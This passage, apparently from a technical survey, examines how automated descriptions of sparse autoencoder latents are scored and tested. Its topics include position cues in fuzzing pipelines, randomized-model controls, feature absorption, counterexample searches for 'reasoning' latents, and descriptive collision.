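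1. It cuts each firing passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91.3 percent of these passages, the ninth token has the highest activation.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of that maximum, so the ninth token nearly always gets a mark.
3. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. But it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in every passage and almost never on the ninth token.

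Someone who knows this can ignore the description and accept a passage whenever its ninth token is marked. If 96 percent of the firing passages have that mark and none of the others do, balanced accuracy is (0.96 + 1)/2, or 0.98. Chen measured 0.979 for this rule, while the two language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838 (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B).

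The number of marks also indicates whether the feature fired in a passage. Non-firing passages average 3.6 marks and firing passages 1.9, because the pipeline bases the number of marks in non-firing passages on all active tokens but marks only the stronger ones in firing passages. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

More generally, suppose a rule reads some property of the marks, such as their number. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of this property in firing passages and $P_-$ its distribution in the others. Then the rule's balanced accuracy satisfies

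$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Identical distributions therefore limit every such rule to 0.5. A pipeline could achieve this by copying the mark positions of a random firing passage onto each non-firing one. Chen derived this repair but didn't build or test it.

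Other pipelines have different cues. The table includes delphi, the current version of EleutherAI's software, and OpenAI's set of simulated neuron activations.

| Data | What the rule uses | Rule | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2, fuzzing | A mark on the ninth token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2, fuzzing | The number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | The number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
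| Delphi, fuzzing | No mark on the 25th of 32 tokens | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL, simulation | Whether the passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 latents. The last row gives correlations instead of balanced accuracies. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting a constant activation on those five and zero elsewhere scores higher than GPT-4's published simulations. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. SAEBench also centers its passages on the strongest activation but shows them without marks, so these rules can't be applied there.

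A simulation score can be split to show how much of it comes from telling strong passages apart from weak ones:

$$r = r_{\text{tokens}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})} + r_{\text{passages}}\sqrt{B\hat{B}}$$

Here $r_{\text{tokens}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{passages}}$ is the correlation between the averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the simulated activations. A predictor that outputs each passage's true average for every token scores exactly $\sqrt{B}$, which is 0.288 on OpenAI's data. On the same data, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160, but about three quarters of that difference came from the second term. Reporting only $r$ would make Jev look better at predicting individual tokens than it was.

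### What the rules do and don't refute

A rule can beat a scorer even if the scorer doesn't use the rule's cue. If the language models had relied fully on the central mark, they would have scored about 0.98, not 0.84. Chen looked at the few items in a smaller set of 50 latents where the cue gives the wrong answer. Each of three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 firing passages without a central mark and rejected all five non-firing passages that had one. These results give no sign that the scorers followed the cue, though 16 items per scorer are too few to settle the matter. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks, because they did somewhat better on latents for which counting marks works well.

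The result shows that a fuzzing score of 0.84 doesn't establish that a description is good, since a rule that uses no description scores higher. Chen proposes reporting the best such rule next to every score. By this standard, a score is evidence about the description only if it beats the rule's score on the same items and falls to that level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. This seems right, although it depends on someone thinking of the right rules to try.

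The main figure of 0.979 is also uncertain because the stored runs don't record which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess about the seed would change where the marks fall in non-firing passages. If they fell at random, about a fifth of these passages would have one on the ninth token (3.6 marks among 17 tokens). The rule would then score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the scorers ($p = 0.16$). The 0.969 from counting marks is safer because it doesn't depend on where they fall.

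### Cutting windows at random offsets

Chen also tried to build passages that don't reveal where the feature fires. Joining four short passages into a longer one didn't work, because the strong activations just moved from the center of the whole to the centers of the four pieces. A rule based on those positions had a correlation of 0.496, while Jev, reading the descriptions, had 0.476.

The successful fix was to cut a 64-token window from ordinary web text around each firing, with the firing at a random position in the window. Each of 49 latents got five such windows and five random ones. Predicting a firing at the center then gave a correlation of 0.003, and predicting one at the best single position for all latents gave 0.015.

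| Simulation on the new windows | Real descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both scorers clearly used the descriptions. Predicting the right tokens within a window accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331. Chen also scored an oracle that uses the real activations to pick the best position for each latent. The oracle scored 0.171, and Llama's score wasn't distinguishable from that. With ten windows per latent, one position can fit quite well by luck, so a score near 0.2 is weak evidence about any single description.

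Rebuilding a test set this way requires recomputing the activations, which can go wrong. GPT-2's first position has an unusually large activation vector, and the autoencoder Chen used was trained with a beginning-of-text token there. Without that token, the recomputed activations of a typical latent had a correlation of only 0.08 with the values on Neuronpedia, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

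Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new windows, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower. Part of the drop may have other causes, since the new windows are longer and more of them are random text. A lower average also doesn't mean that the order of the latents changed. Chen had decided in advance to call the cue harmful if the stored scores correlated more strongly with the central-token rule than with the new scores. The result didn't meet that criterion, since the stored scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the new scores.

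Chen's study gives no evidence that published rankings of latents are wrong, but it doesn't strongly support them either, because it tested only one scorer and one autoencoder. On artificial rankings, the test detected a distortion only once the position cue had a weight of about 0.6. Comparisons between pipelines are more doubtful than rankings within one, since a latent could score higher in one pipeline only because of how that pipeline cuts its passages, a possibility Chen didn't test.

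### Test examples that the explainer has read

Delphi has another problem, which neither shuffling nor explanation-free rules would reveal. It draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed. Chen found that, as a result, the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent.

If a description is right about all ten examples the explainer has read and 60 percent of the other 40, its score would be (10 + 24)/50, or 0.68. Chen didn't measure how much including those ten raises scores, and the real effect may be smaller. But including them would favor descriptions that copy details from their examples over descriptions that state a general pattern.

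Shuffling descriptions among latents can't reveal whether a description was scored on the same passages used to write it. Another latent's description was written from different passages, so it lacks this unfair advantage and the score falls, just as it would in a sound test. An explanation-free rule can't reveal the overlap either, because it doesn't use the description. Comparing the two lists of passages before scoring reveals it directly.

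### Randomizing the language model

Even a fair score for an accurate description leaves open whether the language model learned the thing described. To find out, researchers can train an autoencoder on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of neural network that nearly all current language models use.) They compared five versions of each model:

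- The normal trained model
- The model as it was before training
- A model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- The same, but with the trained model's original token vectors
- The trained model with a new random vector for a token every time it occurs

They trained autoencoders on several layers of each version, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents per autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, and only the version whose token vectors keep changing scores near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

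Random networks can get good scores because they don't destroy the information in their input. Each token still has a fixed input vector, and random layers transform it in a consistent way. Heap and colleagues show this with a simple model. If a short list of active properties $z$ produces an activation vector $x = Dz$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

If a vector is the sum of a few features, a random linear layer turns it into a sum of the same features with different directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. The layers of a real network aren't purely linear, but small experiments suggest that random nonlinear layers also preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. If a token gets a new vector each time it appears, the activation no longer tracks the word, so there is nothing consistent to describe.

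As one would expect, some of these latents fire on a single token across unrelated contexts. One from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the token "trainers". Its strongest examples include tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes, but its description begins with nouns for people who train others. A latent from a model with random weights fires on "Stark" in Starkville, "Stark Raving" and Tony Stark.

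The main reply to the experiment is that a latent in a random network may really track a token. "The token trainers" would then be an accurate and testable description of the first latent, and it would deserve its high score. Similar scores for random and trained models therefore show that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, not that the scores are wrong. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

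They also found a measure that does separate the two. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 bits if it fires on a single token and 3 bits if it spreads its activation evenly over eight. In trained models, the average entropy rises in later layers. In random ones it is usually lower, and the latents that fire on many different tokens tend to have poor descriptions. Only the trained models produced latents with both high entropy and good scores. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained model, because the version with ever-changing vectors also has high entropy, though its descriptions score near chance.

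To claim that a latent reflects something learned, a researcher should compare it with latents from a random model that fire on a similar variety of tokens. This comparison is informative for the "Arabic script" latent, which fires on many different tokens. If a latent fires only on "papers", a random model probably has an equally good one, so the researcher should name it only as a detector of that token.

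### Randomizing the autoencoder

The remaining control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted kinds of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder directions, which determine what makes each latent fire, stay at their random starting values. Training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
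- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions stay random, but training can change the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Training can change the encoder freely and the decoder a little. Each decoder direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

GPT-4o mini described 200 latents of each kind, then predicted which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of the passages activated it and half were chosen at random. The reported accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On tests of whether single latents can identify a known concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On tests of editing facts by changing latents, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

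The 0.87 needs careful interpretation because the near match comes from the soft-frozen decoder, the least random of the three. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found a median of 0.54, close to chance, for an untrained autoencoder. Descriptions get worse as more of the autoencoder is random, which is what one would hope to see.

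The soft-frozen decoder is also probably not nearly random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being allowed to line up with a given true direction is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. But a latent doesn't have to line up exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong resemblance. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should fire, which is what the descriptions are about.

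The experiment does show that a good score for a description doesn't establish that the language model uses the latent's decoder direction. This matters to anyone who steers the model along that direction because the description fits when the latent fires. If almost a third of the frozen encoder's random detectors can score above 0.7, a single latent in a very large dictionary may reach that score by luck.

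The claim that the baselines match full training is also a little too strong. Over three training runs, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. The description scores come from a single run, so they don't show how much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is noise.

Korznikov's team also tested autoencoders on artificial data, for which the true directions are known. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be true in real models. They then trained four types of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them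 common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per vector, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none.

The result depends heavily on the type of autoencoder and the data. The artificial directions also occur independently of one another, unlike the properties of real text. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language models, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a case against using them. The artificial data shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well even when many of its latents match none of the true directions. This matters for naming because a description of such a latent could still predict when it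 fires, even though the latent wouldn't correspond to any one of the features that produced the data.

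## Searching for counterexamples

A description can beat all of these baselines and still be wrong about kinds of text that the test didn't contain. Random samples rarely include the passages that would best reveal such errors, so testers have to search for or write them.

Low precision means the latent stays at zero on some text that fits the description, and low recall means it fires on text that doesn't fit. Studies that treat the latent as a detector call the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. Testers need new passages that fit the description to find the first kind of error, and passages that nearly fit it to find the second.

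### Passages that almost fit

Suppose an explainer describes a latent as firing on the word "bank" when it means a financial institution. A tester could try these invented sentences:

| Sentence | Change | Prediction | What a wrong prediction would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| She deposited the check at the bank. | None | Fires on "bank" | The description is wrong or too broad |
| She deposited the check at the office. | One word | Stays at zero | The latent responds to payments |
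| The river had burst its bank. | The same word in another sense | Stays at zero | The latent responds to the word in any sense |
| The lender raised its mortgage rates. | The same topic without the word | Stays at zero | The latent responds to finance in general |

Sentences that differ by only one word are especially informative, because few other things can explain a change in activation. Word order also matters, because a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens. If a latent fires on "bank" in "she sat on the bank of the river", that doesn't show that it confuses the two senses of the word, because "river" comes after "bank".

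If the latent stays at zero on the river sentence, as predicted, the sentence is a hard negative and can also test the wording of the description. A scorer that reads only the description should reject the sentence. If the scorer accepts it, the wording is too broad, even if the writer meant the financial sense.

Writing such sentences by hand for thousands of latents is impractical, but a program can search a corpus for them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negative sentences by their similarity to sentences on which the latent fires. This is far more efficient than random sampling, which would rarely find the other uses of "stop" from the earlier invented example.

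They also think automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity, and they address both faults. Their explainer writes a description as a set of components, so a latent that responds to two unrelated things can have a component for each. It then revises the description repeatedly with a tree search. In general, a tree search tries several revisions, continues from the promising ones, and can return to an earlier version if a revision turns out badly. They report that the component format and the tree search both improve descriptions, and that testing with similar negatives exposes biases in existing methods.

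The measure of similarity affects which errors a test can find. If the measure mostly reflects topic, a search based on passages about banking will find other passages about money and few about rivers. Adding passages that contain the trigger word "bank", or passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions, would fill that gap.

A score on hard negatives also has to be adjusted for how often hard negatives and firing windows occur before it can be used to estimate precision on ordinary text. Suppose a scorer wrongly accepts 30 percent of the hard negatives, which make up one window in 1,000, and accepts all the firing windows, which make up one in 10,000. Every 10,000 windows then produce three false predictions and one correct one, so precision is 25 percent. If hard negatives were ten times rarer, precision would be 77 percent.

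### Passages that should make the latent fire

The simplest way to find texts that fit a description but don't activate the latent is to test the latent on passages that a language model writes from the description, as FADE's clarity measure does. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which describes a way to train explainers using latents' activations, gives two examples. Neuronpedia's description of latent 1943 referred to instructions for web development, but passages written from it didn't activate the latent at all. Passages written from a narrower description, of the programming language Dart and objects such as "package:flutter", activated it very strongly. Latent 31936 was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but passages written from that description didn't activate it either, and it turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show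 the paper's method at its best, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

If a passage written from a description fails to activate the latent, the description may be wrong, or the latent may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these possibilities by doing without a description. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its firing examples, and measure it as follows:

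1. They collect 15 firing examples from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random draw that favors higher activations.
2. They cut each example to the firing token and the ten tokens on either side.
3. GPT-4.1 mini reads the examples and writes ten new texts like them.
4. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

In early trials, they also gave the writer an automatically generated description of the latent, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general.

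The main test used an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity, but among the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer texts. But we would expect fewer than one to fire on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23.

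Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had misunderstood the examples. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with firing examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a latent, they judged 79 percent indistinguishable from that latent's examples and only one unrelated. They judged 83 percent of genuine firing texts indistinguishable. They correctly rated all 16 texts written for a different latent as unrelated or only weakly related. At least one annotator was an author, but the blinding makes this less worrying.

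The new texts were therefore good imitations by human standards. A latent that doesn't fire on them might have arbitrary gaps, or it might respond to something in the examples that neither people nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed. In either case, a description based on what people see in the examples will predict firings that don't happen.

Texts written from a latent's description and texts written from its examples are most useful together. If the latent fires on the texts written from its examples but not on those written from its description, the description needs changing. If it fires on neither, a better description may not exist.

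Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any latent that had too few examples or that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its examples after they were shortened. This removed 51 percent of latents from the smaller autoencoders and 79 percent from the largest. The filters keep shortened text from causing false failures, but they leave rare latents and those that need a long context untested.

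### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty is one cause of gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a latent for a general concept can stop firing on special cases because more specific latents fire instead. They call this feature absorption, and it arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so ideally a "short" latent and a "starts with S" latent would both fire on it, but the training loss favors firing only the "short" latent.

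Suppose the "starts with S" and "short" features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If both latents fire with an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. If the direction of the "short" latent is instead the sum of the two, that latent can reconstruct the same vector alone. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that fires on S-words except "short".

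In an experiment with artificial data, Chanin's team generated vectors from four features and trained an autoencoder with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on vectors that contained the specific one.

Latents in real models also miss some of the cases their names cover. In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It stays at zero on "short", although the model can name the word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

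To test whether latent 1085 carries information about the first letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activation vector. The probe gave them a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so the two latents contribute about equally along that direction. The researchers then zeroed latents one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short", and zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

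The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in autoencoders that had more latents or let fewer fire at once. Their measure counts a case only if the general latent is at exactly zero and a single other latent has by far the largest effect, so it probably underestimates the problem. Karvonen and colleagues extended it in SAEBench to cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. A later audit by Chanin, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that even the better SAEBench measures are noisier than the field had assumed, so small differences in absorption scores between autoencoders mean little.

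Latents can also divide a concept through feature splitting, which is different from absorption. In another autoencoder, Chanin's team found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A short description can cover each of these latents, whereas absorption leaves exceptions that can only be listed. The "Arabic script" latent that stays at zero on "al-" might be an example of either, since nobody has reported whether the latent that covers "al-" also carries the general Arabic direction.

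Firing patterns alone can't settle such questions. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) shows that pairing two latents because one fires only where the other does often links unrelated concepts. Chanin's team also used the decoder direction and the effect of removing the latent, which makes their evidence much stronger.

### "Reasoning" latents

Counterexamples are even more important when a name refers to something the model does rather than something in the text. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step, with activations on other text. But words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let" are also common in reasoning traces, so a latent that responds only to "wait" will distinguish them from other text quite well.

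Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested latents found in this way. (The ICML conference version is called *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*) They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning latent:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text just because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning traces.
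- Its activation stays much the same when someone rewrites the text in different words but keeps the reasoning.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect latents that fail. In their model, the activation vector on a reasoning trace is the sum of a fixed cue, such as the one for "wait", and a part that varies from trace to trace over many directions. With orthogonal decoder directions of length 1, the sparsity penalty shrinks each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, the varying part has a typical length of 1 spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8. The varying part has a typical strength of only 0.1 in each direction, so only about 1 percent of its squared length survives. The model assumes that the varying part has no direction common to all reasoning traces.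 If it had one, the autoencoder could preserve that direction as easily as the cue. The argument therefore explains how cue detectors could arise but doesn't rule out reasoning detectors.

**Choosing the candidates.** The study used six open models, two sets of reasoning traces and ordinary text from the Pile. One set has traces for 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and the other covers questions on many subjects. For each setting, the researchers took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each corpus and recorded every latent's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the latents by the standardized difference between the two averages, known as Cohen's $d$:

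$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the average activations on reasoning and ordinary passages, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The top 100 latents in each setting became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main settings, which by convention is a medium to large difference.

**Inserting tokens.** The researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate fired most strongly, and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. Their methods included putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, and inserting a phrase together with the words that usually come before it. They classified each candidate by the largest increase from any method, again measured by $d$. The table below adds up the results from the 14 main settings. Some latents are counted more than once because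 they were candidates in two settings.

| Largest effect of the inserted tokens | Share of the 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90 percent of candidate features activate after a few tokens are inserted, across 22 settings. But that range comes from the 14 main settings, and including the other eight widens it to 43 to 96 percent. The range also counts small effects, which deserve less weight because taking the best of several methods makes a small difference more likely to arise by chance.

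In one setting, inserting tokens into ordinary passages raised the median activation from 26 to 69, less than half of the way to the median of 144 on reasoning traces. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning traces, but a few very high values can dominate an average, so the median better describes a typical candidate.

Token insertion shows that a few words are enough to raise the activation. This is a problem for the name "reasoning" but not for every name. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, should activate when someone adds the words "Golden Gate Bridge" to a recipe. Even a latent for reasoning might fire on "wait", because the word is evidence that reasoning is under way.

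**Writing counterexamples.** The candidates that token insertion barely affected, at most 20 from each setting, went on to a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a latent's strongest tokens and examples with their activations, and generated a hypothesis about what pattern the latent detects. It then wrote text that contains this pattern but no reasoning. An example of such text is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay, the biggest issue". It also paraphrased the strongest reasoning examples, keeping their logic but changing the style.

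Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the latent's highest activation on it was more than half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent's activation on it was below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find at least three of each, and then made a final judgment from all the evidence.

None of the 248 latents in the main settings qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and Gemini classified 236 of them as tracking something else with high confidence. None of the 117 latents from three other models qualified either. Many latents responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to a formal style, as in "We are given". The researchers report how many rounds the search took for 153 latents, and three quarters of these needed no more than two.

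### Were the criteria too strict?

A search with ten attempts will find errors in any imperfect detector. If a latent is wrong on 5 percent of the texts that a tester tries, 100 texts should produce about five counterexamples, but the latent would still be useful for many purposes. The study shows that counterexamples exist, but not how often the latents would make such errors on ordinary text.

Even so, strictness alone probably doesn't explain the result. For the "Arabic script" latent, false negatives such as "al-" would be easy to find, but false positives would be much harder, because nearly all of its strong firings are on Arabic script. The reasoning candidates had both false positives and false negatives, and most of them failed quickly, even though the thresholds require large changes in activation.

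The test would be easier to judge if the researchers had also run it on latents with well-established names. If some of those had passed, the result of zero out of 248 would be more convincing. The labels also depend heavily on Gemini, which wrote the texts and made the final judgment. A paraphrase may lose some of the reasoning, and a text that begins with "Let's break down" may contain some. A blinded human check like the one Tian's team used would help rule out mislabeled texts.

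The candidates may also have been poor. Mathematical reasoning traces differ from web text in subject and notation as well as in reasoning, so the ranking can pick out latents for algebra or formal prose. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents on the mathematics traces were also in the top 100 on the general questions. A latent that tracked reasoning in general should be in both lists. Comparing reasoning traces with direct answers to the same questions would be a fairer way to choose candidates.

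The study doesn't show that the models lack reasoning or that sparse autoencoders can't represent it. Ma and colleagues say that the relevant information may be spread over many latents, or that a latent may respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. Passages of 64 tokens may also be too short for anything that develops over a long argument. In a side experiment, they amplified three of the top candidates and report that benchmark results changed little or got worse. Amplifying one latent reduced accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 37.9 percent to 13.6 percent, and amplifying another reduced it to 20.2 percent. These drops could simply mean that the amplification damaged the model, so they are weak evidence about what the latents represent.

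The result is a good reason not to call a latent a "reasoning feature" just because its activations differ between two collections of text. The same applies to the labels "deception" and "honesty" if the only evidence is a similar comparison.

### Rules for revising a description

The right revision depends on the pattern of the counterexamples:

| What the tester finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The latent stays at zero on a whole kind of text that fits the description | Narrow the description to exclude it |
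| The latent fires on closely related text that the description excludes | Widen the description |
| The latent fires on two or more unrelated kinds of text | Split the description into components and test each one |
| The latent misses scattered cases, and another latent covers them | Keep the description, list the known exceptions and give the other latent's number |
| A few words activate the latent whatever the text is about | Name the words, not the concept they suggest |
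| Every revision leads to new counterexamples of a different kind | Drop the description and keep only the number |

A single counterexample rarely justifies changing a description, since latents are noisy and a scorer or writer can make mistakes. It is better to write ten more texts of the same kind and see how many also contradict the description. If most do, the exception is real and probably worth stating. If only one does, the tester can record it as an error and leave the description unchanged.

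Once a text has led to a revision, it counts as one of the examples used to write the description, so the revised description needs a test on new text. The test should include both passages that fit the description and passages that almost fit, because narrowing a description to remove false predictions can easily exclude texts on which the feature does fire. It should also be large enough to support the conclusion. If a revised description makes no mistakes on 10 new hard negatives, its true error rate on such texts could still be as high as 26 percent (the 95 percent upper bound). With no mistakes on 60, the upper bound is about 5 percent.

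It also helps to decide in advance how many revisions to allow. For the latent that fires on "Hates" in film titles, one more round might test "Hates" in a newspaper headline, "hates" in an ordinary sentence, and film titles with "Loves" in the same position. If the latent also fires on the headline, "in film titles" has to be removed from the description, and the shorter description then has to be tested on new headlines and titles.

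## Telling a latent apart from others with the same description

A description can accurately predict when a latent fires and still fit dozens of other latents about as well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one latent has several meanings.

McCann counted collisions in a public set of 722 latents from autoencoders for two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labeled the latents by hand for an earlier study of circuits, usually in three words or fewer. They used only 235 different labels. In total, 593 latents (82.1 percent) shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". The experts' notes suggest that these 101 aren't interchangeable. Some fire in algebra or scientific text, some fire in several languages,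 and some make "are" or "were" more likely. (McCann's totals for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate that the paper mentions doesn't explain the difference.)

The 82.1 percent figure may not hold for ordinary latents. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural, so this set has unusually many latents for such a narrow subject. McCann expects different latents to share automatic descriptions at least as often but didn't measure this.

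### How far a label narrows the choice

Picking out one latent from $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the candidates. For 722 latents, that is 9.50 bits. If $n$ latents share a label, a reader who knows the label still lacks $\log_2 n$ bits. Subtracting the average shortfall gives the information that the labels supply:

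$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The index $a$ runs over the labels, and $n_a$ is the number of latents with label $a$. The 129 latents with a unique label add nothing to the sum. "Plural nouns" adds $(101/722) \times \log_2 101$, or 0.93 bits, and the full sum is 2.85 bits. The labels therefore supply $9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65$ bits, or 70 percent of what a reader needs. The missing 2.85 bits leave the reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates ($2^{2.85}$). That is an average, and the actual number ranges from one for a unique label to 101 for "plural nouns".

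The measure depends only on whether labels differ, not on whether they are right. Adding a serial number to every label would raise the total to 9.50 bits without adding any information about what the latents do. McCann also suggests dividing a description's detection score by the number of latents that share it, which has the same weakness. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009, but trivially rewording one latent's description would restore that latent's score to 0.95.

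### Testing a description against the most similar latents

McCann's main proposal, the discrimination score, is harder to cheat. It tests whether a description separates its latent from the ones that fire on the most similar texts:

1. For each other latent, calculate the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. Keep the eight most similar latents as neighbors.
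3. For each neighbor, draw four pairs of texts. The described latent fires on the first text but not the second, and the neighbor fires on the second but not the first.
4. Give a scorer the description and ask for the probability of a firing on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher probability.

Suppose two latents both have the label "plural nouns". Latent A fires on 100 texts and latent B on 120, including 80 on which both fire, so their Jaccard similarity is 80/140, or 0.57. The test uses only the 20 texts on which A fires alone, such as "The enzymes were stable at low temperatures", and the 40 on which B fires alone, such as "The neighbors were asleep by nine". A scorer given the description "plural nouns" assigns both kinds of text a high probability, so it ranks them in a roughly random order and the score is about 0.5. If A's description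 is "plural nouns in scientific writing", the scorer assigns the sentence about enzymes a much higher probability, and it ranks A's text above B's in nearly every pair.

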